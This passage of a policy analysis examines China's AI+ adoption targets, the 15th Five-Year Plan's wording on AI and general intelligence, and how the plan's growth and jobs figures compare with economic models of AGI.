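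Those last two judgements are hard to reconcile, because a target that nobody can measure isn't impossible to hit and may be very easy. Sheehan seems to have had a demanding definition in mind, in which most of the economy really works with AI, and on that definition the scepticism still looks right. On the NDRC's definition, whatever it is, China is already past 80%. The statistics bureau's figure for factories shows that officials can measure the spread of AI when they first choose which population to count.

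For more on the idea that the targets are gestures, Sheehan points readers to Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread and publishes the *ChinAI* newsletter. Ding's broader work helps explain why Beijing might want to make such a gesture. His earlier essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* argued that observers pay too much attention to whether China can invent new AI and too little to whether it can get AI into use. It found a significant gap in China's use of AI, partly because Chinese firms had been slow to adopt earlier information technologies. Sheehan also quotes a later assessment in *ChinAI*, which called the rush by state firms and local governments to adopt DeepSeek's models in 2025 "shallow, narrow, and slow".

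Sheehan disagrees with Ding and thinks China has been very good at spreading technology over the past twenty years. But if China's leaders share Ding's worry, they have a reason to set adoption targets however powerful they expect AI to become: to improve adoption, where they think China is weak. That makes the targets weaker evidence for the tool reading than they first seem.

The objection to treating the targets as mere signals is that officials' careers depend on them. Harvard D3, a research institute, summarises research describing "cascading" implementation, in which local governments quickly turn central targets into their own mandates. Chongqing, for example, has promised to pass 70% in 2026. A city that puts a percentage and a date in its own plan will need to report something when the date comes. Sheehan partly agrees, saying that officials who respond to such a plan can expect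 better performance marks and faster promotion. But in Sheehan's account, they can earn these with almost any visible action on AI.

Both sides can be right, because a target may be too vague for Beijing to audit and still be specific enough to make a local official nervous. A sensible official would then pick the definition that is easiest to satisfy. In the economy of 100 firms, that means helping firms buy tools, which moves the score to 80%. Helping them hand a process over to agents is slow, may fail, and moves the score only from 8% to perhaps 10%. If the State Council announces in 2027 that it has met its target, that will show that the campaign reached officials, but it will be much weaker evidence of how Chinese firms work.

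The NDRC, which is in charge of the targets, may yet narrow the choice. In November 2026, more than a year after the State Council set the targets, Wang said the ministry would write a guide to classifying the situations in which people use AI, Yicai reported. Such a guide could give every province the same list to use when counting.

### What the choice of measure reveals

A penetration rate counts users regardless of what they are using. At Mengniu, a dairy company, an agent asks farm workers about a sick cow and suggests a diagnosis. The company says this has cut the time to assess a case from about a day and a half to two hours. At ZTE's base in Nanjing, agents decide among themselves which box goes to which point on the production line, and when. A future agent might manage the whole plant and design its products. Each of these would add one firm to the total, so the rate could be 90%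 whether AI in China mostly filled in forms or did most of the country's thinking.

We therefore can't infer from the figures alone which China the planners expected. Sia and Yang cite METR, an American research organisation, which found that the length of the tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. From this they conclude that, once China reaches 70%, passing 90% by 2030 is likely to be a "natural progression". This suggests that some Chinese readers interpreted the targets in light of fast-growing AI capability. But the State Council's sentence contains no such reasoning, and better agents don't guarantee more users. Firms might adopt weak agents faster than strong ones because weak agents are cheap and safe, while strong ones are hard to supervise.

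Planners who cared most about capability could have set a goal for how long a task AI should be able to finish alone, or for the share of working hours it should take over. Li's count of active agents is closer to such a measure, since an agent must complete tasks to be counted and the count has no upper limit. The State Council chose a percentage, which cannot exceed 100% (unless it counts devices per head) and will have little room to rise after 2030. For 2035 it gives no percentage and refers only to a "new stage" of development.

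The path from 70% to 90% also looks like the usual course of consumer technologies such as phones and mobile payments, which spread quickly through the middle of a population and then slowly through the reluctant remainder. This fits a government that thinks of AI as something people take up, as they took up the internet. It supports the tool reading only modestly, because growth in any percentage has to slow as it nears 100.

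The choice of agents suggests the opposite. The State Council could have limited its target to AI phones, cars and household robots, as in an ordinary plan for consumer electronics, but it added software that can carry out tasks. Since it also wants agents in dangerous or understaffed jobs, it was expecting them to do some of what employees do. By Shaqiu's count, about one in six Chinese enterprises used an agent at the end of 2024. Eight months later, the State Council committed to having most people or firms hand tasks to such software by 2027, though it is unclear which of these, if either, the target counts. To set that target, a government must expect AI to be more than a better search engine, but it need not believe in AGI, since an agent can book freight or check customs forms without anything close to human-level ability.

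## What the 15th Five-Year Plan says about AI and general intelligence

The Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations gave the AI+ initiative its highest backing so far. This backing takes up part of paragraph 14, the last of four in the section on scientific self-reliance and new quality productive forces. Geopolitechs' unofficial English translation, *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, titles the paragraph "Deeply Advance the Construction of Digital China".

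Paragraph 14 starts with data markets and the digital economy. The Central Committee then calls for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies, and for a better supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It tells officials to "comprehensively implement" AI+, to let AI lead a change in how scientists do research, and to combine AI with industry, culture, people's livelihoods and social governance. It also tells them to seize "the commanding heights of AI industrial applications". It ends the paragraph by calling for stronger AI governance and regulation of internet platforms.

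The Chinese word for commanding heights, 制高点 (*zhigaodian*), is a military term for ground that overlooks the rest of the field. At the start of the same part, the Central Committee wants China to seize the commanding heights of science and technology in general. For AI, it identifies those heights as industrial applications, whereas a government racing to build AGI would probably have chosen the models.

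The Central Committee's list of core technologies that deserve "extraordinary measures" covers chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but not AI. The omission is weak evidence about how highly China's leaders rank AI, because the list seems to cover things that China fears foreigners could cut off, and AI runs on two of them, chips and software.

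Paragraph 14 doesn't mention AGI. The rest of the recommendations probably don't either, since AI Safety in China found no major national policy document that used the term between 2023 and March 2026.

The CCP Central Committee's survey of the years ahead is just as reserved and doesn't mention AI by name. In CSET's translation, the Committee expects a new technological revolution to bring "accelerating breakthroughs" and worries about great-power rivalry, weak demand, jobs and an ageing population. The final plan's chapter on the development environment, an analysis that the planning law requires, is very similar and doesn't name AI either. "Technological revolution" may well include AI, since the NDRC has called AI the core engine of that revolution. But these passages were the obvious place for leaders to write that AI would change the next five years more than anything else, if they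 believed this and were willing to publish it.

### Chips, clouds and models

The final plan is much longer. Hofman (2026), in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, estimates its length at about 80,000 Chinese characters and finds few major surprises, partly because the planners incorporated the October guidance. The final plan expands paragraph 14 into a part with three chapters. Chapter 12 covers the inputs to AI, chapter 13 its uses, and chapter 14 the rules.

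Chapter 12 begins with data centres. The plan calls for building them in an orderly way around national hubs, with extra capacity in other places where users need a fast response. It supports government purchases of computing services and the leasing of computing power, and aims to lower the cost of computing for small firms.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees this as a response to American chip controls. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Schaefer argues that Beijing can do little more to speed up chip research but can waste fewer of the chips it has. Local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet targets, often with little regard for demand or the power supply. Many state firms and agencies also run small data centres, which compete for the same scarce chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would.

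Schaefer also cites data from CAICT, a state-backed think tank, that put the "cloud utilization rate" at about 28% in China and roughly 60% in the United States, but doesn't define the rate. Schaefer attributes the gap to the years when state firms and agencies ran their own data centres.

The planners are more hesitant about the very large clusters that developers need to train the biggest models. The AI+ opinion asked for breakthroughs in such clusters, while the plan calls for 论证建设 (*lunzheng jianshe*), or assessing the case for building them. The plan uses the same verb for an international research station on the moon and a defence against near-Earth asteroids. Planners use it for expensive projects that are not yet settled, so the wording doesn't commit them to building the clusters, though it doesn't show a lack of interest either.

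The plan also calls for "coordinated innovation" in models, chips, cloud and applications, which it abbreviates as 模芯云用 (*mo xin yun yong*). Under this approach, a developer adapts its model to Chinese chips, a cloud company rents out the model and the chips, and other firms build applications on them. Those firms' payments and complaints then help shape the next chip and the next model.

Some companies were already doing this. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, writes in the DigiChina collection that Zhipu AI adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the plan was final, because large public contracts in practice required it. Alibaba Cloud has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design. A supply chain free of American parts would be equally useful to a government that wanted hospital assistants and to one that wanted AGI, so this part of the plan gives little evidence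 for one reading over the other.

The plan's research agenda is harder to reconcile with the Tony Blair Institute's summary, "Diffusion, not development". A box on frontier science lists AI first among eight fields, ahead of quantum technology and nuclear fusion. The plan calls for high-performance AI chips, new basic architectures for models, interpretable algorithms, and research on AI safety. Another box, on new industries, calls for research on "physical AI" and faster progress on humanoid robots.

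### AI+ without the targets

Chapter 13 orders officials to "fully implement" the AI+ initiative. Its opening sentence closely follows paragraph 14 of the recommendations, including the reference to commanding heights. Both passages omit two of the opinion's six areas, consumption and global cooperation, and add culture. A box later in the chapter lists all six original areas and puts culture under livelihoods, so the planners don't seem to have changed their minds about where AI should be used.

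Most of that box condenses the opinion. The additions are mainly practical, such as using AI to help control the power grid and forecast renewable energy output, and opening "experience centres" for AI products. The planners also want to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. They are more cautious about AI's role in science than the Party was in October, when it called in its recommendations for AI to lead a change in how research is done. The planners tell officials to explore new, AI-driven research methods faster.

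The State Council's 70% and 90% adoption targets don't appear in the plan, and none of the plan's twenty headline indicators measures the use of AI. The omission matters because the planning law requires the government to break the main indicators down into yearly targets. The adoption targets still stand because the State Council opinion that set them does. But the planners gave figures for nursing beds, forest cover and nursery places, and they may have left out AI adoption because nobody had decided what the adoption figures measured.

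### Safety as a matter of regulation

Chapter 14 of the plan calls for better laws and ethical rules for AI, and for stronger versions of existing systems such as algorithm registration and safety assessments. It also calls for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to AI Safety in China, this language is very close to Xi Jinping's remarks at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

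The only AI harms the chapter names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. AI Safety in China says these are a small part of the risks, but also calls general language sensible in a document that has to last five years.

The plan's part on national security covers food, energy, finance, cyberspace and industrial accidents, but the Chinese term for AI doesn't appear in it. The planners do connect AI with security in chapter 13, where they want officials to use it to detect threats and respond faster. They seem to see AI much more as a way to keep the country safe than as a danger to it.

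Some people in Beijing had raised the danger of losing control of AI. At the March 2026 meetings where the legislature approved the plan, the industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people". Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a delegate to China's top political advisory body, warned that AI could escape human control.

### What changed from the 14th plan

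Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 14th, from 2021. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, counts 30 in the new plan.

Chorzempa probably counted each use of the term "AI" and Concordia each passage about AI, though neither explains the method. The characters for AI, 人工智能 (*rengong zhineng*), occur 53 times in the final plan, one more than Chorzempa found. Of these, 17 are in the box on AI+, including seven in its title and headings. Leaving headings aside, the characters occur in 33 sentences. A count of every "intelligent" device, agent and robot would be higher than both counts.

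Forty of the 53 uses are in the part on digital development. The 14th plan also had such a part, with four chapters covering the digital economy, digital society, digital government and the "digital ecosystem", according to the contents list of the Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要*. Planners have since replaced the word for "digital" in several titles with 数智 (*shuzhi*), which EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, renders as "digital-intelligent". The 15th plan also has a separate chapter on the inputs to AI.

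The new plan also changes the order of its parts, putting industry second and science third, where the 14th plan put innovation second and industry third. AI Safety in China describes a similar shift in AI policy, from treating AI mainly as a field of frontier research to focusing on putting it to productive use. On AI safety, the 14th plan referred only briefly to speeding up innovation in safety technology.

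Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues in the DigiChina collection that AI used to be one priority among many and is now "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". That may be slightly overstated, since most of the plan still covers subjects such as farmland, railways and pensions, where AI plays little or no part. Much of the increase in mentions of AI would also have happened under almost any leadership, because ChatGPT came out more than a year after the 14th plan. A government that still mentioned AI only six times in 2026 would have been very unusual.

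### Twelve characters on general AI

The line about AGI takes up twelve of the plan's roughly 80,000 characters and is in chapter 12, in the section on models and algorithms. It reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (*tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan lujing*), or "explore development paths for general AI".

The plan mentions general intelligence in the second half of a sentence. The first half encourages innovation in intelligent agents, multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world) and swarm intelligence (which comes from many agents working together). In the previous sentence, the plan calls for more efficient ways to train and run models. In the next, it supports both general-purpose large models and models for particular industries, and calls for valuable applications to drive improvements in them.

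The line is therefore one item in a list of engineering tasks, with no budget, date or responsible ministry. Officials are to look for paths to AGI, which is a much earlier step than building it. The plan still goes further than the AI+ opinion of August 2025, in which the State Council supported "multi-path technology exploration" without saying what it might lead to, whereas the plan names AGI.

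The verbs in Chinese plans seem to have no official ranking, but the planners clearly didn't treat them as interchangeable. The table lists the wording on AI roughly from firmest to most tentative.

| Wording in the final plan | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "Fully implement" (全面实施) | The AI+ initiative |
| "Speed up breakthroughs" (加快突破) | The basic theory and core technologies of AI |
| "Encourage" (鼓励) | Multimodal AI, agents, embodied and swarm intelligence |
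| "Speed up exploration" (加快探索) | AI-driven ways of doing research |
| "Assess the case for building" (论证建设) | Very large computing clusters |
| "Explore" (探索) | Development paths for general AI |

AGI ranks at or near the bottom of the plan's AI priorities. The plan calls for speeding up even the exploration of AI-driven research, but not the exploration of paths to AGI.

The plan's other uses of "explore" help show what the word commits officials to. They are also to explore spring and autumn breaks for schoolchildren, a longer period of compulsory education, and better ways to tax capital gains. The government could do any of these, but hasn't decided exactly how, or perhaps whether.

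"Explore" doesn't have to mean that something is distant or doubtful, though. The planners also want officials to explore "sandbox" regulation, in which companies try out new products within set limits, even though officials have been doing this for years. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points out in the DigiChina collection that Chinese regulators already work this way with driverless cars, and that robotaxis have spread to more than 20 Chinese cities.

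AI Safety in China takes "exploring pathways" to imply neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any single route to AGI. That seems right, but we can infer little more from the verb, since a government could use it whether it expected AGI in five years or in fifty.

### General-purpose AI or AGI?

The English translation of the line is also in dispute. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, argues in the DigiChina collection that 通用人工智能 means "general-purpose" AI. On this reading, a system is general if people can use it for a wide range of things. American definitions of AGI usually concern how closely a system's intelligence resembles a human's. Costigan still thinks the line acknowledges AGI as a worthwhile goal for researchers, but she doesn't think Beijing is staking the country's future on it.

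Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, defends translating 通用人工智能 as "AGI". Qian accepts that the phrase could safely be read as "general-purpose AI" when the government used it in 2017, but notes that the new plan mentions general-purpose large models (通用大模型) separately in the next sentence. Qian argues that the planners could have used that term alone if they had only meant AI with many uses, so 通用人工智能 should mean something more.

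This argument counts against the weakest reading, that the line is only about better versions of today's chatbots. The verb also supports Qian's reading, because nobody has to look for a path to something that already exists. Costigan too takes the word "pathways" as a sign of a longer-term goal, so the two writers disagree more about how to translate the line than about what it means.

But Qian's argument doesn't show that the planners meant human-level AI. They could have had in mind a future system that does far more kinds of work than today's models but is still worse than people at many of them. The sentence about large models also gives Costigan some support. There the planners contrast 通用 (*tongyong*) with "industry-specific", so the word means "general-purpose". They use it the same way when they ask for both general-purpose and special-purpose quantum computers.

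In the final plan's box on frontier science, under brain research, the planners also want scientists to build "brain-like general intelligence systems" (类脑通用智能系统, *leinao tongyong zhineng xitong*), a phrase neither writer discusses. "General" seems to describe the intelligence itself here, since the systems are supposed to resemble a brain. The verb is also stronger, "build" instead of "explore". Costigan writes that the line in chapter 12 is as close as the plan gets to mentioning AGI, but this phrase is arguably closer.

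The mention of general intelligence shows that the planners were willing to put it on a list of scientific goals, but it may not mean much more than that. The phrase comes at the end of an item that is mostly about how the brain works and how to treat its diseases, and it may be ordinary vocabulary in a research field that imitates the brain on a modest scale.

How Chinese scientists use the term also matters, because they would do the exploring. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has 通用人工智能 in its Chinese name, and its dean, Zhu Song-chun, counts emotions and language among the true marks of human intelligence. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense and respond to its physical and social surroundings. Both describe a kind of mind, which is much more than a product with many uses. Their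 ideas also differ from the common view in American laboratories that AI will reach general intelligence mainly by writing software and improving itself.

Qian adds that the words around the line resemble what Chinese scientists had already said about AGI. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University discussed swarms of agents and collective intelligence in a 2025 speech on AGI. In 2024, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, described combining general and specialised models as a path to AGI. If the planners borrowed this language from the scientists, they probably use 通用人工智能 in the same sense. But agents and specialised models were common topics in Chinese AI by then, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

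"AGI" is probably the better translation, as long as readers don't assume the American definition. The planners seem to mean AI much more general than anything available today. They don't say whether it would have to match people at most or all cognitive work.

### How new the line is

The line is new to China's five-year plans, and AI Safety in China calls it the most novel addition to the plan's AI content. China's central authorities had used the phrase before, in the State Council's 2017 plan for developing AI and briefly at a Politburo session in April 2023. The new plan is their first use of it since that session.

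Including this task in a five-year plan could still make a practical difference, because under the planning law, central government money goes first to tasks that the plan names. The plan attaches no project to this task, so nobody is automatically entitled to funds for it, but laboratories and local governments can now quote it when they apply for them. Its wording fits AGI research much better than that of the AI+ initiative, which, Qian reports, state-backed laboratories were already interpreting creatively to justify such research.

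It isn't clear who added the phrase. It was missing from the August 2025 opinion and from paragraph 14 of the October recommendations, but it was in the plan by March. The NDRC led the drafting during those months, and the Party's central leadership had to deliberate on the result, so the leaders at least accepted the phrase. Qian sees Zheng's Politburo briefing as the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence at the top. But the briefing came before all three documents, and the first two left AGI out, so the briefing alone can't explain the timing.

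Costigan says that Premier Li Qiang's 2026 Government Work Report, delivered at the same session of the legislature, doesn't mention AGI. Costigan concludes that AGI was important enough for the five-year plan but not urgent enough for the one-year plan. That is plausible, though a work report mostly lists tasks for ministries in the coming months, and it is hard to see what they would do about AGI by the end of the year. Li did call for faster adoption of AI agents and better AI governance, which ministries could start on immediately.

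## The growth and jobs the plans assume

China's planners wrote little about how capable AI will become, but their figures for the economy it will be part of have output growing by 4% to 5% a year, nearly everyone in work, and pay rising with productivity.

### Fewer workers, weak demand and no property boom

For decades China grew by moving farm workers into factories and by building homes, roads and railways. The property market turned down in 2021, and the population is now shrinking and ageing. In EUCLERA's translation of the final plan, the planners list weak demand, pressure on jobs, and risks in real estate, local government debt and smaller banks. The Party has added most of these worries since its recommendations for the 14th plan, according to a market analysis on the Hong Kong financial site Finet. The Party also changed one of the strengths it lists, from abundant "human resources"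 to abundant "talent resources", which suggests it no longer counts on sheer numbers of workers.

AI can help with some of these problems more than others. Robots and agents can do work that there are too few people to do, and data centres and chip factories give investors somewhere to put money that once went into flats. Weak consumption is harder for AI to fix, because AI mostly adds to supply, and the planners describe "the contradiction between strong supply and weak demand" as acute. If AI also puts people out of work, they will spend less. The plan's aim of markedly raising household consumption's share of the economy therefore depends on wages and social security at least as much as on AI.

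The main economic case for AI is productivity. In January 2024 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the core sign of new quality productive forces, his term for technology-driven growth, would be a large rise in total factor productivity. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that added labour or capital can't explain.

### How much productivity growth China needs

Economists usually split growth into its sources with this formula:

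g(Y) = g(A) + a·g(K) + (1−a)·g(L)

Here g(Y) is the growth rate of output, g(K) that of capital (machines, buildings and software), g(L) that of labour (counted in workers or hours), and g(A) that of total factor productivity. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is capital's share of national income. If a is 0.5, 1% more capital raises output by 0.5%, and so does 1% more labour.

Economists can't observe g(A) directly, so they measure the other terms and treat the remainder as productivity growth. That remainder includes better technology, but also better management, workers moving from low-productivity farms to cities, and any errors in measuring the other terms.

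Suppose, for illustration, that output is to grow by 4.5% a year, capital grows by 5%, labour shrinks by 0.5%, and a is 0.5. Capital then contributes 2.5 points and labour subtracts 0.25, so productivity has to supply the remaining 2.25 points, half of all growth. If capital grew by only 4% because nothing fully replaced the building boom, productivity would have to supply 2.75 points.

AI alone would fall well short of this, at least on cautious estimates. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's upper bound for AI's effect, a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years. Spread evenly, that is less than 0.07 points a year, or about 3% of what the example requires. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a more generous estimate from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, that widespread adoption could eventually raise yearly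 world output by 7% over a ten-year period. That would be roughly 0.7 points a year, a little under a third of what the example requires. Neither estimate is specific to China, but they suggest that planners either expect more from AI than Acemoglu does or expect most of the gain to come from other sources, such as further urbanisation and market reform.

The plan doesn't settle which. It calls for total factor productivity to "rise steadily" and gives no number.

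### The figures planners wrote down

Most of the official figures are in the plan's box of twenty headline indicators. The others come from a Party study guide to the recommendations, the government's yearly growth target and a ministerial press conference.

| Measure | Latest figure | Aim or projection | Source of the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2026–2030 | 5% (2025) | "Within a reasonable range", set yearly | Final plan |
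| GDP growth in 2026 | – | 4.5% to 5% | Yearly target |
| GDP per head | – | Double the 2020 level by 2035 | Final plan |
| Average GDP growth to 2035 | – | 4.17% a year | Party study guide |
| Labour productivity growth | 6.1% (2025) | Faster than GDP | Final plan |
| Core digital industries' share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% by 2030 | Final plan |
| Research spending growth | 9.1% (2025) | Over 7% a year | Final plan |
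| Urban unemployment | 5.2% (2025) | Under 5.5% | Final plan |
| Size of AI-related industries | – | Over 10 trillion yuan by 2030 | NDRC head |

The plan sets no number for GDP growth, but it implies one. Zheng Bei, a deputy head of the NDRC, said the promise to double GDP per head contains a "stable expectation" of average growth over the next ten years, according to Huanqiu's *规划纲要草案设置20项主要指标 有力支撑现代化战略接续落实*, a report on the draft plan's indicators. The study guide puts the figure at 4.17% a year, which is the GDP growth needed for GDP per head to pass $20,000 by 2035 if the population falls by about 0.2% a year, according to Reuters. The guide describes China as "fully qualified" to manage this, given its technological progress and institutional innovation.

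The figure for the decade is below the target for 2026, so growth can slow and China can still meet its 2035 goal. According to the analysis on Finet, growth of about 4.5% a year until 2030 and 4.0% after that would be enough. If AGI arrived near the end of the 2020s, the gains would show up mainly after 2030, yet China could meet its goal while growing more slowly in those years than it does now.

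The labour productivity aim is easy to meet, and China could meet it without AI because its workforce is shrinking as the population ages. Labour productivity is output per worker, so it grows faster than output whenever the number of workers falls. In 2025 output grew by 5% and labour productivity by 6.1%, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1%.

The digital economy's share of GDP is more informative, because it covers the industries that make and sell digital technology, including much of AI. The planners want it to rise by two percentage points between 2024 and 2030, after a rise of 2.7 points in the previous four years, from 7.8% to 10.5%. If GDP grows by about 4.5% a year, these industries would have to grow by between 7% and 8% a year to meet the target. That would be healthy growth for a large sector, but slower than before.

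The largest number is for AI-related industries, which NDRC head Zheng Shanjie said in March 2026 would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan ($1.45 trillion) by the end of the plan period, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). China's GDP passed 140 trillion yuan in 2025 and would be about 174 trillion in 2030 if it grew by 4.5% a year, so 10 trillion would be less than 6% of it. The real share is probably smaller, because figures of this kind usually measure sales, while GDP measures only the value each firm adds.

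The "AI-related" figure of 10 trillion yuan covers far more than the 1.2 trillion yuan that Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives for the "core AI industry" in 2025, so comparing the two would overstate growth, at more than 50% a year. At the same press conference, Zheng also projected over 10 trillion yuan for six "emerging pillar industries", including chips, aerospace and intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China's emerging pillar industries to surpass 10t yuan in 2030* (2026) puts their total at nearly 6 trillion in 2025, so they would need to grow by about 11% a year.

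Zheng's projection for AI isn't new, either. The State Council's 2017 AI plan already set 2030 targets of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core industry and more than 10 trillion for related industries. China passed the first figure about five years early, but Zheng still repeated the second. Officials chose that figure five years before ChatGPT, so it's weak evidence of what they expect from AI now.

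### What AGI would do to these figures

The growth formula shows how AGI could greatly raise China's growth. The labour term is now negative because people are retiring. If AI could do any job, each new system would be equivalent to an extra worker, and firms could add AI systems far faster than families can raise children. If this effective workforce grew by 30% a year and everything else in the earlier example stayed the same, labour would contribute 15 percentage points to growth instead of −0.25, and output would grow by almost 20% a year. The example illustrates the mechanism but is crude, because the weight a would be unlikely to stay at 0.5 in such an economy.

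Economists have modelled this mechanism. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses as one of its cases Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's baseline AGI scenario, in which AI takes over all work within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Once automation is complete, capital can do anything labour can, and growth settles at 18% a year. The same paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible by the end of this decade.

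At 4.17% a year an economy grows by half in ten years. At 18% it grows more than fivefold.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, links the computing power that goes into AI to the share of tasks AI can automate, and links that automation to growth and further investment. It also includes adjustment costs, because firms take time to reorganize. Users set the parameters, so GATE gives many possible paths instead of one forecast. How quickly AI changes the economy in each path depends on assumptions people still disagree about.

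These futures differ from an ordinary boom in whether human thinking remains necessary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario called "AI as a tool", in which AI raises output but the economy still depends on scarce human thinking, so AI has only a limited effect on how income is divided. If AI can fully automate some essential tasks but not others, workers move to the remaining ones and earn more there. Once human thinking is no longer essential, growth probably speeds up and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

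China's planners want wages to rise in line with labour productivity, and household incomes in line with GDP. Both aims make sense if AI is a tool, and they could still be met under partial automation, but they make no sense in an economy where wages collapse.

### Why planners might write them anyway

Chinese planners like targets they can beat, because an official who misses one has to explain why. Trivium China's *China aiming for minimum 4.17% average annual growth over next decade* (2025) accordingly treats that rate as a floor. The 14th plan aimed to raise the digital economy's share of GDP to 10% by 2025, and China passed that a year early. The targets for unemployment (below 5.5%), research spending growth (above 7%) and labour productivity growth (faster than GDP) haven't changed since the 14th plan was adopted in 2021. The targets are therefore better evidence of the growth planners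 think they can count on than of the growth they think is possible.

The planners could also expect AGI but doubt that it would raise growth quickly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* discusses the work of the economist Charles Jones, who argues that growth depends on the "weak links" that remain after AI has automated everything else. Suppose a drug takes five years to design and five to test on patients. If AI made the design instant, the testing would still take five years. Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that automation can cause explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work on the "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on reorganising themselves and the measured gains come later. On this view, a country might have AGI in 2029 and still report ordinary growth in 2030.

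This reply is strong for 2030 but weaker for 2035. Five years is a short time to rebuild hospitals and factories, but by 2035 AGI would have had longer to remove some of the weak links itself. Planners who expected this would probably not accept slower growth in the 2030s.

China's planners call some indicators "binding" and others "anticipatory". *读懂“十五五”主要指标的深意*, a commentary on Huanqiu, describes the binding ones as hard tasks and the anticipatory ones as suggestions based on forecasts. Growth, productivity, the digital share and unemployment are all anticipatory, so they should reflect what planners expect, but politics also shapes them, some more than others. No Chinese government would publish a forecast of 15% unemployment, whatever it privately believed, because the forecast alone could frighten households into saving more. Zheng Bei also said that the wording on GDP was partly meant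 to leave room for reform and restructuring, so the growth aim serves to influence officials as well as to predict.

The digital share is harder to explain this way. A forecast that digital industries would reach 20% of GDP would have alarmed nobody and would have pleased the technology firms and the provinces that host them, but the planners chose 12.5%. Caution about targets can explain some of the gap, but if the planners were confident that AI would transform the economy within five years, they could have shown it here with little political risk.

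The figures are therefore good evidence that China's leaders don't expect AGI to arrive by 2030 and quickly transform the economy. They do little to rule out that the leaders think AGI might arrive by then, or that they think it will arrive but take ten or twenty years to have its full effect. Even in Korinek and Suh's scenario, full automation takes 20 years and the early years look fairly normal.

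### From one clause on jobs to eighteen tasks

Officials have written much more about employment than about AI and growth, and their concern has risen quickly.

Jobs took up part of one item in the AI+ opinion of August 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*, the State Council called for training people in AI, assessing the risk to jobs, and steering innovation towards uses that create work. It also wanted officials to choose the degree of automation in manufacturing "scientifically", which implies that more automation isn't always better. In October, the Party's Central Committee called for better monitoring and early warning of how new technologies affect employment.

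On 27 January 2026, the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced that it was drafting a separate document on AI and jobs (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). In June the State Council issued its employment plan for 2026 to 2030, which makes avoiding large-scale unemployment the "bottom line". The plan also requires tracking the jobs that AI creates and destroys, a requirement that The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs a national priority* calls a "political hedge".

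The promised document came out on 23 October. The State Council's General Office issued it as Document No. 29 of 2026, which gave it more authority than a ministry notice. It sets 18 tasks. Officials are to introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, and to be cautious about its "scope, intensity and pace" in labour-intensive industries. Where an AI project needs market-access approval and could seriously harm employment, they must assess the risk to jobs as part of the review. Robotaxis would be an obvious candidate for this assessment. For other projects, local officials have more discretion.

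The General Office also encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn workers before a large AI rollout and help them find other work. It doesn't say how long the period should last or who should pay. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, also describe the buffer period as something the government urges employers to adopt.

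People who lose their jobs are to get career advice, training, help starting a business, and the unemployment insurance they are already entitled to. The General Office wants to extend pensions and injury cover for gig workers, and to stop employers from using algorithms to discriminate or deny people rest. It also tells officials to survey how AI affects jobs and set up centres to research it.

Workers already had some legal protection. Geopolitechs reports that in 2025 Beijing's labour arbitration authority published cases in which replacing a role with AI didn't count as a "material change in objective circumstances", which Chinese employers can use as grounds for ending a contract. The arbitrators in effect treated automation as the company's choice and held the company responsible for it.

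China can worry about job losses while running short of workers because the shortages and the losses affect different people. The employment plan names the mismatch between workers and jobs as the main problem, and according to a 2026 commentary on Huanqiu, a record number of university graduates was expected that year. AI may help a mine that can't recruit, but it may also do the junior accounting work a graduate hoped to get. In an article translated by Geopolitechs, Gong Piming, a researcher at an NDRC think tank, lists software engineers, customer service staff and junior accountants among the first people affected, and warns that displacement is spreading to more skilled occupations.

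### How much job loss the measures could absorb

Unemployment averaged 5.2% in 2025, and the plan sets a ceiling of 5.5%. China has roughly 470 million urban workers, so the ceiling leaves room for about 1.5 million more unemployed people. AI could displace many more workers than that without breaching the ceiling if nearly all of them found other work or left the labour force. The final plan reports more than 62 million new urban jobs over the previous five years, and officials are counting on that kind of turnover to continue.

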